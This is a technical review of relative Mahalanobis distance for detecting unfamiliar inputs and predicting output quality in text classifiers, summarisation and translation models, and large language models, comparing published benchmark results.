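*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset to measure how well classifiers detect these out-of-scope requests. Researchers usually call it CLINC, after the company behind it. It contains 23,700 queries, of which 22,500 belong to 150 intents in ten domains, including banking, travel and cooking. Each intent has 100 queries for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing. The other 1,200 queries are out of scope, and 1,000 of them are for testing.

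One out-of-scope query is "create a contact labeled mom". The assistant can text mom, because texting is one of its intents, but it cannot create a contact.

Crowd workers wrote the in-scope and out-of-scope queries in the same way, which makes this a near-OOD test. Some out-of-scope queries came from workers who tried to write a request for one of the intents but wrote one that fit none of them. Others came from prompts on topics the researchers found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69% of the queries from those prompts were out-of-scope, so somebody who knew all 150 intents had to check them.

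Larson and colleagues found that a fine-tuned BERT, their best classifier on in-scope queries, chose the right intent for about 96% of them. With a threshold on its probabilities, it caught only 52.3% of the out-of-scope queries. Training on 250 out-of-scope examples as an extra class raised the study's best out-of-scope recall to 66%, achieved by a different classifier.

### BERT before and after fine-tuning

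Ren and colleagues used a standard BERT model, both pre-trained and after fine-tuning with three passes over the CLINC training queries. The fine-tuned model classified 96.53% of in-scope queries correctly.

| BERT on CLINC | Plain distance | Relative distance | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained only | 75.48% | 91.98% | none |
| Fine-tuned | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |

The gain on the pre-trained model is about as large as the algebra would allow. BERT in its usual size computes 768 features, and 150 intents leave at most 149 class-separating directions, so at least 619 directions cancel in the relative distance. Suppose all the difference between in-scope and out-of-scope queries lay in those 149 directions, and every direction added equal, independent noise to the plain distance. Removing the other 619 would cut the noise by a factor of about 2.3 and raise the AUROC from 75% to about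 94%. The measured 91.98% is slightly lower, which is reasonable because the relative distance also discards part of the signal in the directions it keeps.

Fine-tuning raised the AUROC of the plain distance by 22 points and that of the relative distance by less than 6, probably for the same reasons as on CIFAR. The remaining gap of 0.30 points is too small to rank the two. By a standard approximation, an AUROC near 98% has a sampling error of about 0.3 points with 1,000 out-of-scope and 4,500 in-scope test queries. The difference between the two scores should vary less than that, but the result still comes from one model.

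The length of training may also matter, as it did for BERT on bacterial DNA. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned for only three epochs on 15,000 short queries and don't report how the CLINC scores changed during training. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) fine-tunes RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, for 45 epochs.

These results look far better than the 52.3% recall from 2019, though MSP, like the 2019 method, uses the classifier's probabilities. Part of the difference comes from the threshold. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold that scored best on validation over all intents, counting out-of-scope as an intent. The validation set has 3,000 in-scope queries and 100 out-of-scope ones, so if every query counts equally, the best threshold rarely rejects anything. AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

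Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022) found a similar problem with distance scores on dialogue data. The scores had high AUROCs on the test set, but thresholds chosen on the validation set transferred poorly and reduced accuracy. Reserving part of the validation data for choosing the threshold largely solved the problem.

### Is the gain confined to frozen features?

On CLINC, relative Mahalanobis distance gives a large gain with frozen features and none with fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned BERT for DNA is an exception, with a gain of 16 points. One dataset and one model are not enough to establish a trend for ordinary text classification.

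Some later work assumes this advantage. *Self-Regulated Data-Free Knowledge Amalgamation for Text Classification* (2024) uses the relative distance to judge how familiar a text is to each of several trained classifiers. It cites the 2021 study for the claim that the relative distance performs better on both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, but the four benchmarks in that study were all near-OOD.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) directly compares the relative and plain distances as uncertainty scores for models that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The relative distance had the higher AUROC for every combination of open-weight model and dataset. In five of these combinations, the plain distance scored between 38.6% and 50.6%, no better than guessing, while the relative distance scored between 68.1% and 85.9%. The gains are larger than on frozen BERT, but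 the inputs are screenshots with instructions, and the study tests uncertainty estimation rather than detection of unfamiliar text.

Frozen features don't guarantee a gain, either. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, the subtraction raised the average false positive rate on five ImageNet test sets from 33.8% to 41.4% for DINOv2, an image network trained without labels.

### The plain distance and nearest neighbours

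Text researchers had already settled on the plain Mahalanobis distance before the relative version appeared. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021) compared detectors on three intent datasets and found that the plain distance on fine-tuned transformers beat the others by a wide margin. Much of the later work keeps that distance and changes its inputs.

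*Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) changes how a fine-tuned RoBERTa combines its internal vectors into one vector per text. This raised the AUROC of the plain Mahalanobis distance by 0.54 to 5.87 points across four in-distribution datasets. *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection* (2022) replaces the distance with a score called TRUSTED. With a BERT classifier for 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion posts, the average AUROC was 93.7% for MSP, 98.8% for the plain distance and 99.9% for TRUSTED. The plain distance is already so close to 100% there that subtracting a background Gaussian could improve it very little.

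A pre-trained model can detect far-OOD text almost perfectly without any fine-tuning. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023), the plain Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the nearest training examples both had AUROCs of 100.0% on text from other domains. On near-OOD text, where some topics of a news collection were known and others unfamiliar, the nearest-neighbour score reached 92.7% after one epoch of fine-tuning, compared with 82.9% for the plain distance and 73.9% for MSP.

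That ten-point deficit shows that the plain distance can do poorly on fine-tuned text features, so the subtraction may still help after fine-tuning. But after one epoch the classifier was only 74.5% accurate, and its features may still have been close to those of the pre-trained model.

Nearest neighbours also performed best in the broadest of these comparisons. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on short news headlines in seven classes and tested eight detectors, which included neither the standard nor the relative Mahalanobis distance. They averaged the AUROCs over five training runs.

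| Unfamiliar text | Group | MSP | Energy | VIM | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines from ten other news classes | near | 74.2% | 77.6% | 79.9% | 80.1% |
| Tweets on similar topics | near | 74.8% | 84.8% | 89.2% | 92.9% |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | far | 84.2% | 92.6% | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | far | 96.6% | 99.6% | 90.6% | 99.8% |
| Texts in other languages | distinct | 95.1% | 98.7% | 98.1% | 99.6% |

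The new headline classes are by far the hardest row for nearest neighbours. MSP is also weak on them, and the best detector still misorders a fifth of the pairs. This row is the most similar to CLINC, because the unfamiliar texts have the same style and source as the known ones. A test of the relative distance would be most informative here.

For very large language models, a simple cosine distance, which compares only the directions of vectors, may be enough. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) tested common detectors on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, both before and after fine-tuning, and cosine distance performed best. The paper attributes this to large models spreading their vectors evenly in all directions, whereas smaller models of the BERT family concentrate them in a few.

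Detectors at that scale can also use a background model without Gaussians. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) compares a text's likelihood under a fine-tuned model with that under the original model, much as the 2019 DNA detector compared two sequence models. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the likelihood ratio separated far-OOD text almost perfectly. Simple distances on RoBERTa do that too, so this result does little to show whether the ratio is needed.

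### New topics and new styles

Text can be unfamiliar because its topic is new or because its source or style has changed. Film and restaurant reviews, for instance, share the labels "positive" and "negative" but differ in almost everything else. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023) tested both kinds of change. The plain Mahalanobis distance on pre-trained features detected changes of style very well but failed on new classes. Fine-tuning improved detection of new classes, but it gradually destroyed general knowledge about language that the classifier didn't need, which weakened detection of style changes.

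The low score of the plain distance on frozen BERT fits this finding, since CLINC's out-of-scope queries change the topic but keep the style. Subtracting the background distance removes directions in which the known classes coincide, and features of style and source probably lie mostly there. On frozen features, the relative distance might therefore help an operator catch new kinds of customer request, but it could make text from the wrong source harder to catch. Nobody seems to have compared the two distances on text from the wrong source.

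### Text without classes

Many current uses of OOD detection on text have no classes. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) studies systems that answer questions from a fixed collection of documents and should reject questions the collection doesn't cover. Its Mahalanobis baseline fits one Gaussian to the vectors of in-domain questions and measures the distance to the mean. This is the marginal distance that the relative distance subtracts. Treating all the questions as a single class would make the class and background Gaussians identical, so every input would have a relative distance of zero.

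Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, face the same difficulty when they treat harmful prompts to a language model as OOD inputs. They use about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections as known data and take the vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a small pre-trained model, without training it on harmful examples. The relative distance did poorly, with an AUROC of 55.6% to 65.3% on six sets of toxic or hateful text. On six sets of adversarial prompts and attacks, its AUROC was 35.7% to 48.5%, worse than guessing.

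The relative distance depends on how one divides the safe prompts into classes, so this result is not evidence about the subtraction alone. If the three source collections were the classes, for example, at most two of the 1,024 feature directions could affect the score. Those two would describe how the collections differ, and there is no reason for toxicity to show up in them.

Another example in the same paper suggests that the discarded directions carry the signal. The Mahalanobis distance separated 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 73.3% for the Euclidean distance. The test data differ from those of the six benchmarks, so the gap between 94.4% and the relative distance's figures doesn't measure how much performance is lost by using the relative distance.

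The benchmark tables contain one closer comparison, between the relative distance and a Gaussian detector that the paper credits to Lee and colleagues, who introduced the plain distance. The Gaussian detector beat the relative distance on all six toxic sets, with AUROCs between 62.5% and 72.8%. On the adversarial prompts it lost on five of six sets, but both methods mostly scored below 50% there. The paper lists a Mahalanobis detector separately, so this is not a direct comparison of the plain and relative distances.

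Ganguly and colleagues' own detector uses three embedding models and four counts of how each prompt and the safe prompts fall within one another's neighbourhoods. Its better version scored above 96% on all six toxic sets. Two of the four counts depend on the other prompts in the test batch, which a score for a single input does not use. Harmful prompts that arrive one at a time among thousands of safe ones could therefore be harder to detect than the benchmark suggests.

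## Summaries, translations and language model answers

A model that writes summaries has no classes to measure distance from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) keeps the subtraction but changes the data behind the two Gaussians. It fits one to the task's training texts, such as news articles, and the other to a broad sample of the web. The resulting score detects unfamiliar texts well but is much worse at detecting wrong answers, the use that later work on large language models has mostly tested.

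### One Gaussian for the task and one for the web

The models in the 2022 study are encoder–decoder transformers. The encoder produces a vector for each input token (a word or part of a word), and the decoder produces one for each output token as it generates the text. Averaging the encoder's final vectors gives a feature vector for the input, and averaging the decoder's final vectors gives one for the output. The input and output therefore have separate scores, each with its own pair of Gaussians.

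| Score | Data for the task Gaussian | Data for the background Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Training documents or sentences | Texts from a web corpus |
| Output | Human-written summaries or translations | The model's own outputs for the web corpus |

With a single task Gaussian, the formula needs no minimum over classes. The plain distance here is the squared distance to the task Gaussian, and the relative score subtracts the squared distance to the background Gaussian from it.

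Using the model's own outputs for the output background means that people don't have to write summaries of thousands of web pages. Ren and colleagues add that outputs on unfamiliar pages tend to contain more defects, which makes them differ more from the human-written texts.

The background Gaussian has to be fitted to texts from outside the task, because without classes, the distances from two Gaussians fitted to the same texts would cancel completely. With an outside corpus, shared directions no longer cancel exactly, whereas they do in the 2021 formula.

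Ren and colleagues suggest reading a negative score as relatively in-domain and a positive one as OOD. This is unreliable in general because it ignores the determinants of the two covariance matrices. Suppose the model has 512 features, and web texts have the same mean as the task texts but 10% more variance in each feature. Task texts would then score about 47 on average and web texts about 51, so a threshold of zero would flag nearly all texts of both kinds as OOD.

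### Detecting unfamiliar documents

For summaries, the researchers fine-tuned the PEGASUS model on XSum, a set of BBC news articles with very short summaries. They fitted the Gaussians to 10,000 examples from XSum and 10,000 from C4, a large crawl of English web pages. The near-OOD sets are news from other publishers (CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom). The far-OOD sets are personal stories from Reddit, forum threads (ForumSum) and chat dialogues (SAMSum).

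They also tested a simpler method on the same data. They trained a logistic regression to distinguish task vectors from background vectors and used its logit for "background" as the score.

| Unfamiliar documents | Input: plain | Input: relative | Input: classifier | Output: plain | Output: relative | Output: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 65.1% | 82.8% | 99.7% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
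| Newsroom | 79.9% | 93.0% | 95.9% | 93.3% | 96.2% | 98.2% |
| Reddit stories | 97.4% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| ForumSum | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| SAMSum | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

On inputs, the subtraction raises AUROC by 17.7 points for CNN/DailyMail and 13.1 for Newsroom, but by at most 2.4 for the far-OOD sets, where the plain distance is already close to 100%. On outputs, it adds between one and three points for every dataset. The plain distance does much better on the summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles than on the articles themselves. According to Ren and colleagues, this is likely because a bad summary (repeated text, or text unrelated to the article) looks very different from a human-written one.

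Scores based on the model's own probabilities fail on the news sets. The usual one is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per output token. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Perplexity had an AUROC of 42.4% on CNN/DailyMail, so the model was usually more confident about CNN/DailyMail articles than about BBC ones. Averaging ten randomised runs of the model took ten times the computation and raised the AUROC only to 49.7%.

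Nearest-neighbour distance gave mixed results on inputs. The distance to the 1,000th nearest training vector scored 88.7% on CNN/DailyMail, better than the relative distance, but 74.3% on Newsroom, almost 19 points below the relative distance.

The classifier has the highest AUROC on both news sets and is closely related to the relative distance. If the task and background Gaussians had the same covariance, the relative distance would reduce to a logistic regression, much as class Gaussians with a tied covariance lead to a softmax classifier. Separate covariances make the relative distance more flexible than the classifier, but training chooses the classifier's weights to separate the task from the web as sharply as possible, while the Gaussians only describe each group.

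The classifier's separation is sharper, but it gives news from other publishers scores that largely overlap with those of Reddit stories and chats. The relative distance places these news sets between the BBC articles and the far-OOD sets, and this grading matters later for predicting quality.

### Why legal text looks familiar

The translation experiments used a smaller transformer with 512 features, trained on the English–French data of WMT15, the 2015 edition of a yearly translation competition. Ren and colleagues fitted the Gaussians to 100,000 sentence pairs from WMT15 and another 100,000 from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated sentences from the web. To test how much the choice of background matters, they then replaced ParaCrawl with C4 pages split into sentences. The table gives AUROCs for the input scores, with held-out WMT15 sentences as the familiar set.

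| Unfamiliar sentences | Plain | Relative, ParaCrawl background | Relative, C4 background | Classifier, ParaCrawl background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2014 | 53.4% | 79.8% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| News discussions, 2015 | 67.0% | 86.3% | 91.1% | 90.4% |
| Law | 51.1% | 38.9% | 26.9% | 48.5% |
| Medicine | 70.4% | 84.0% | 81.1% | 81.3% |
| Koran | 73.7% | 95.7% | 95.4% | 96.3% |
| IT | 82.8% | 95.9% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
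| Subtitles | 90.0% | 96.9% | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| Reddit comments | 66.8% | 94.3% | 95.3% | 96.3% |

Except on law, the subtraction raises the AUROC substantially, by 26 points on the 2014 news and more than 27 on Reddit comments. On legal sentences it lowers the AUROC from 51.1% to 38.9%, so the score usually ranks a legal sentence as more familiar than a held-out sentence from the training source.

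The researchers looked for the cause in the vocabulary and found that the legal text overlapped with the training data about as much as the held-out sentences did. In samples of 1,000 sentences, 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal text also occurred in the training data, compared with 45.4% for the held-out sentences. For sequences of one to four words taken together, the legal text's overlap was 7.7%, second only to the held-out sentences at 8.3%.

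Word overlap explains an AUROC near 50%, but not one well below it. The background probably accounts for the rest. Suppose that in one feature the training texts have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, while web texts have a mean of 3 and a variance of 4. The score of an input u is then

u² − (u − 3)²/4

A text at 0, the centre of the training data, scores −2.25. A text at −1 scores −3, the lowest possible score. As in the 2021 formula, the lowest score lies past the centre, on the side away from the background. Legal sentences would fall there if they differed from ordinary web prose in the same ways as the training sentences do, but to a greater degree. The plain distance is symmetric about the centre.

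The C4 test fits this account, since replacing one web corpus with another moved the law result by another 12 points and no other result by more than about five. The two backgrounds rank the sets in only roughly the same order, because IT falls from second most unfamiliar to fourth, and medicine and the 2014 news swap places. Ren and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the order is the same and that their method isn't particularly sensitive to the choice of background. Both corpora are also broad web crawls, so the test doesn't show how the score behaves with a narrow background, such as another news archive.

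### Does an unfamiliar text get a bad summary?

A model trained on BBC articles can often summarise articles from other publishers, so refusing every unfamiliar document would discard useful summaries. Operators usually care more about the quality of the output than about whether the document is unfamiliar, so in the 2022 study crowd workers rated the model's summaries from 1 to 5. Three workers rated each summary, and there were 100 summaries from each of four datasets. The average ratings were 3.5 for XSum, 3.1 for CNN/DailyMail, 2.25 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for SAMSum chats.

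The researchers compared each score with the ratings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of summaries that the score and the raters order the same way, minus the share they order oppositely. Without ties, a correlation of 0.385 means the score and the raters agree on about 69% of pairs, and 0.053 means about 53%. In the table, a higher value means the score predicts quality better.

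| Score | XSum (familiar) | CNN/DailyMail | Reddit stories | SAMSum | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Entailment model | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |
| Plain distance, output | 0.106 | −0.055 | 0.202 | 0.352 | 0.384 |
| Relative distance, output | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Classifier, output | 0.199 | −0.100 | 0.091 | 0.026 | 0.213 |
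| Perplexity and relative distance | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

The entailment model is a separate network that judges whether the article supports the summary.

The relative distance is the best single score on the pooled data and the worst on familiar articles. Its pooled result mostly reflects differences between datasets. Of the 79,800 pairs formed by the 400 summaries, 60,000 compare summaries from different datasets. Sources farther from the BBC also got worse summaries, so a score that depended only on a text's source could do well. The relative distance on inputs is close to such a score, with a correlation of 0.336 on the pooled data and at most 0.133 within any dataset.

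With 100 summaries per dataset, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so 0.053 is indistinguishable from zero, but the 0.314 on SAMSum is not. The output distance therefore picks out the worse summaries of SAMSum's chats, perhaps because the model's failures there are severe enough to produce text unlike any news summary.

Subtracting the background Gaussian adds almost nothing to predicting the quality of summaries, since the plain distance on outputs reaches a correlation of 0.384. It helps more in translation, where the study measured quality with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human one. The pooled correlation was 0.007 for the plain distance on inputs and 0.195 for the relative distance, although perplexity did better than both, at 0.286.

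Better detection doesn't guarantee better prediction of quality. The classifier detects CNN/DailyMail articles almost perfectly, but the model summarizes them nearly as well as it summarizes BBC articles. Scoring CNN/DailyMail articles like chats leads to rejecting many good summaries, and the classifier's pooled correlation with quality is only 0.213.

Legal text has the opposite mismatch. The translation model did better on it than on held-out sentences from its own training source, with an average BLEURT of 0.781 against 0.674. Ranking legal text as familiar is therefore a mistake when identifying a text's source, but correct when deciding which translations to trust.

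### Combining the score with perplexity

Perplexity predicts quality reasonably well on inputs similar to the training data but poorly on others, where the relative distance works better. On familiar articles, perplexity has a correlation of 0.256 with the quality ratings and the distance has almost none. On SAMSum, the correlation is 0.068 for perplexity and 0.314 for the distance. Ren and colleagues relate this to a common distinction in work on uncertainty. Perplexity reflects ambiguity in the task, such as several equally good ways to word a summary, while the distance reflects a lack of training data near the input.

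The two scores have different units, so the researchers convert each into a percentile rank before adding them:

combined score = percentile rank of perplexity + percentile rank of relative distance

One method adds a summary's percentile for perplexity to its percentile for distance, so a summary in the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance scores 120 out of a possible 200. Another fits a linear regression to a random tenth of the data to predict an automatic quality score. On summaries, the percentile sum reached a pooled correlation of 0.415 and the regression 0.422.

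The sum is worse than the relative distance alone on Reddit stories and SAMSum, because perplexity adds mostly noise there. Its largest advantage is on CNN/DailyMail, where it reaches 0.350 while each part alone stays below 0.19. The texts there are unfamiliar but the model can still handle them, which is when an operator most needs a way to choose between outputs.

The score can catch summaries unrelated to the article. For some CNN/DailyMail articles, the model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted". Two of the three articles with the worst combined scores on that dataset had this summary, and raters gave both the lowest mark.

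### Quality against abstention

The study uses the term "selective generation" for showing only the outputs that are likely to be good. It evaluates a score with a quality-versus-abstention curve, which plots the average quality of the outputs that remain after removing the fraction α that the score ranks as most suspect. Suppose ten summaries have an average quality of 0.5, and the three most suspect have a quality of 0.2 each. Withholding those three (α = 0.3) raises the average to 0.63. If a score is unrelated to quality, its curve stays flat.

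For summaries, the combined scores gave the highest quality at almost every abstention rate. The relative distance alone outperformed perplexity and the entailment model at almost every rate. The area under the curve was 0.458 for perplexity, 0.474 for the relative distance on outputs and 0.478 for the percentile sum. The plain distance was again close, at 0.469.

In translation, perplexity was the better single score until the operator withheld about 65% of the outputs, which few operators would do. Beyond that point, the relative distance was better. The percentile sum had an area of 0.647, slightly above the 0.644 of COMET, a separate network trained on human judgements of translation quality. The sum takes much less computation than COMET because it uses only vectors and probabilities that the translation model already produces.

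As α rises in summarisation, Reddit stories and chats disappear first, while BBC and CNN/DailyMail articles remain almost intact until the operator withholds about 30%. In translation, the Koran, subtitles and Reddit comments disappear early, and legal text is among the last to go.

These curves are computed on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar texts, usually with equal numbers from each dataset. If nearly all incoming documents resembled the training data, the relative distance would help much less, because its correlation with quality on XSum is close to zero.

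### Wrong answers from large language models

The 2022 study ended with the expectation that the method would also work for decoder-only models, which include most large language models. Later tests of such models mostly measured whether the distance can identify wrong answers to ordinary questions, which is a different problem.

Early results were discouraging. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) compared uncertainty scores on summarisation, question answering and translation. The relative distance scored between −0.25 and 0.30, while the simplest baseline, the probability the model gave its whole answer, never scored below 0.12. (Papers in this area call this baseline MSP, for maximum sequence probability. This report calls it sequence probability to distinguish it from the softmax score.) On one set of reasoning questions, the relative distance's score changed from −0.25 to 0.24 when a different metric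 was used to judge the answers.

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, ran a larger comparison on two open models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. The seven datasets include trivia, school mathematics, multiple-choice exams, summaries and translations. They measure each score with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which rescales the area under the quality curve:

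PRR = (area for the score − area for random rejection) / (area for perfect rejection − area for random rejection)

A PRR of 1 means the score removes the worst answers first, as a perfect judge would. A PRR of 0 means the score does no better than removing answers at random, and a negative value means it tends to remove the good ones. The table groups both models' answers by length in characters.

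| Score | 1–2 | 3–6 | 7–24 | 25–85 | 86–138 | 139–210 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Plain distance | 0.12 | −0.11 | −0.48 | −0.14 | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Relative distance | −0.10 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.03 | −0.14 |

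The method in the second row asks the model the same question several times and measures how much the answers support one another. It is accurate but slow.

The subtraction improves on the plain distance in five of the seven groups, with one tie. Averaged over the groups, it raises the PRR from −0.17 to −0.01, so a misleading score becomes about as good as a random one. A hybrid of sequence probability and the plain distance did well on question answering, and for Stable LM it was the best method on the mathematics problems. Over all the tasks, though, the hybrid was worse than sequence probability alone in every length group.

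The 2022 results on summaries make this failure less surprising. Vashurin and colleagues reserve 1,000 training examples per dataset for methods that need fitting and draw the test questions from the same datasets. The test questions are therefore familiar, as the inputs were in the XSum column above, where the relative distance had a correlation of 0.053 with quality.

The small fitting set may add to the problem. Mistral 7B has 4,096 features, so a covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 examples is not invertible, and the distance depends heavily on how the software handles directions the examples do not cover. The studies do not separate this effect from that of the lack of novelty.

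### Why a wrong answer can look typical

The relative distance ranked near the bottom in the widest comparison so far. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 scores with three open models on four datasets. The datasets cover answers that go beyond a supplied document, short factual answers, long factual answers, and questions about things that do not exist, which the model should decline to answer. Both the plain and the relative distance were among the five worst scores on 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model.

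Agnimo and colleagues offer a plausible reason. The distance measures how typical an answer is of the reference data, and a false answer comes from the same model as a true one. "The treaty dates from 1848" and "The treaty dates from 1851" produce similar vectors, whichever is correct. The distance can detect text very unlike the reference data, such as the copyright notice in place of a summary, but a fluent factual error has no obvious effect on it.

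They also warn that the result may depend on the fitting data, the background corpus, the network layer and any dimensionality reduction. Their implementation follows the LM-Polygraph toolkit, which the 2024 benchmark also uses, so the poor results in the two comparisons share many design choices and are not fully independent. The models in both comparisons have 7 to 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026.

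Although the distances were consistently near the bottom, no score in the 2026 comparison was reliable on every dataset. For one model on the document-based task, the strongest signal was the length of the answer, with an AUROC of 75%, because longer answers contained more unsupported claims.

### Measuring distance token by token

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, changed several of those design choices. They first confirmed the problem on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. With one averaged vector per answer, the plain and relative distances had PRRs close to or below zero on most datasets. They did better on school mathematics, but still worse than sequence probability.

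Their version keeps a vector for every token and adds a filter:

1. Let the model answer a set of training questions, and keep only the answers that are correct or of acceptable quality.
2. Fit a Gaussian to the vectors of all tokens in those answers, separately for each layer of the network.
3. For the relative distance, fit a background Gaussian in each layer to the tokens that the model generates for a background dataset.
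4. Compute the distance for every token of a new answer and average over the tokens.

This gives far more vectors than one per answer, which should make the covariance easier to estimate. With the filter, the distance measures how far an answer is from the model's good answers rather than from the task as a whole. Without the filter, the PRR was 0.2 to 0.3 lower on a medical dataset and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The middle layers usually worked best, whereas the methods with one vector per answer usually did better with the last layer.

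The best layer varies between tasks, so Vazhentsev and colleagues combine the layers with a linear regression that predicts the quality of an answer from its distances. They fit the Gaussians on some of the training questions and the regression on the rest, presumably because distances are misleadingly small for the tokens used to fit a Gaussian. They then refit the Gaussians on all the training questions.

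The table gives average ranks for the six combinations of three versions and two distances. The averages are for Llama over eleven datasets, some with two quality metrics. A lower rank is better.

| Version | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the distances | 4.75 | 3.69 |
| The same, combined with sequence probability by rank | 4.56 | 2.94 |
| Regression with sequence probability as an extra input | 2.50 | 2.56 |

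The paper's text reports a consistent gain from the relative distance in every version, but the last row does not show one. In the first version, the relative distance has the higher PRR in 12 of 16 comparisons. Once the regression includes sequence probability, each distance has the higher PRR in eight. The largest difference is on a set of science questions, where the relative distance scores 0.542 and the other distance 0.178.

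The regression on token-level relative distances and sequence probability had the best average rank in a comparison with twelve other methods on Llama. On XSum, the regression on relative distances alone reached a PRR of 0.389, whereas sequence probability did worse than random, at −0.343. The token-level scores added 5% to 8% to computing time, while methods that sample several answers took four to eight times as long as generating a single answer.

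In a separate test, the researchers used the relative distance to find false claims in longer texts by Mistral 7B. On its own, it had an AUROC of 64.7%, barely above the 62.0% achieved by using the claim's probability. Another method, which checks whether the model's alternative words would change the meaning of a claim, reached 71.6%. Combining this method with the relative distance by rank raised the AUROC to 75.0%, so the distance added information that the probabilities lacked.

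All of this requires questions with known answers, from the kind of task that the model will face. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained on every dataset except the one under test, the PRR of the regression with sequence probability fell from 0.353 to 0.122 on TruthfulQA, and from 0.575 to 0.304 on the medical questions by one of their two metrics. Sequence probability, which needs no training, scored 0.277 and 0.356. The version that combines the two scores by rank declined less and still had the best average rank, but its PRRs on those two tasks, 0.283 and 0.355, were almost the same as those of sequence probability alone.
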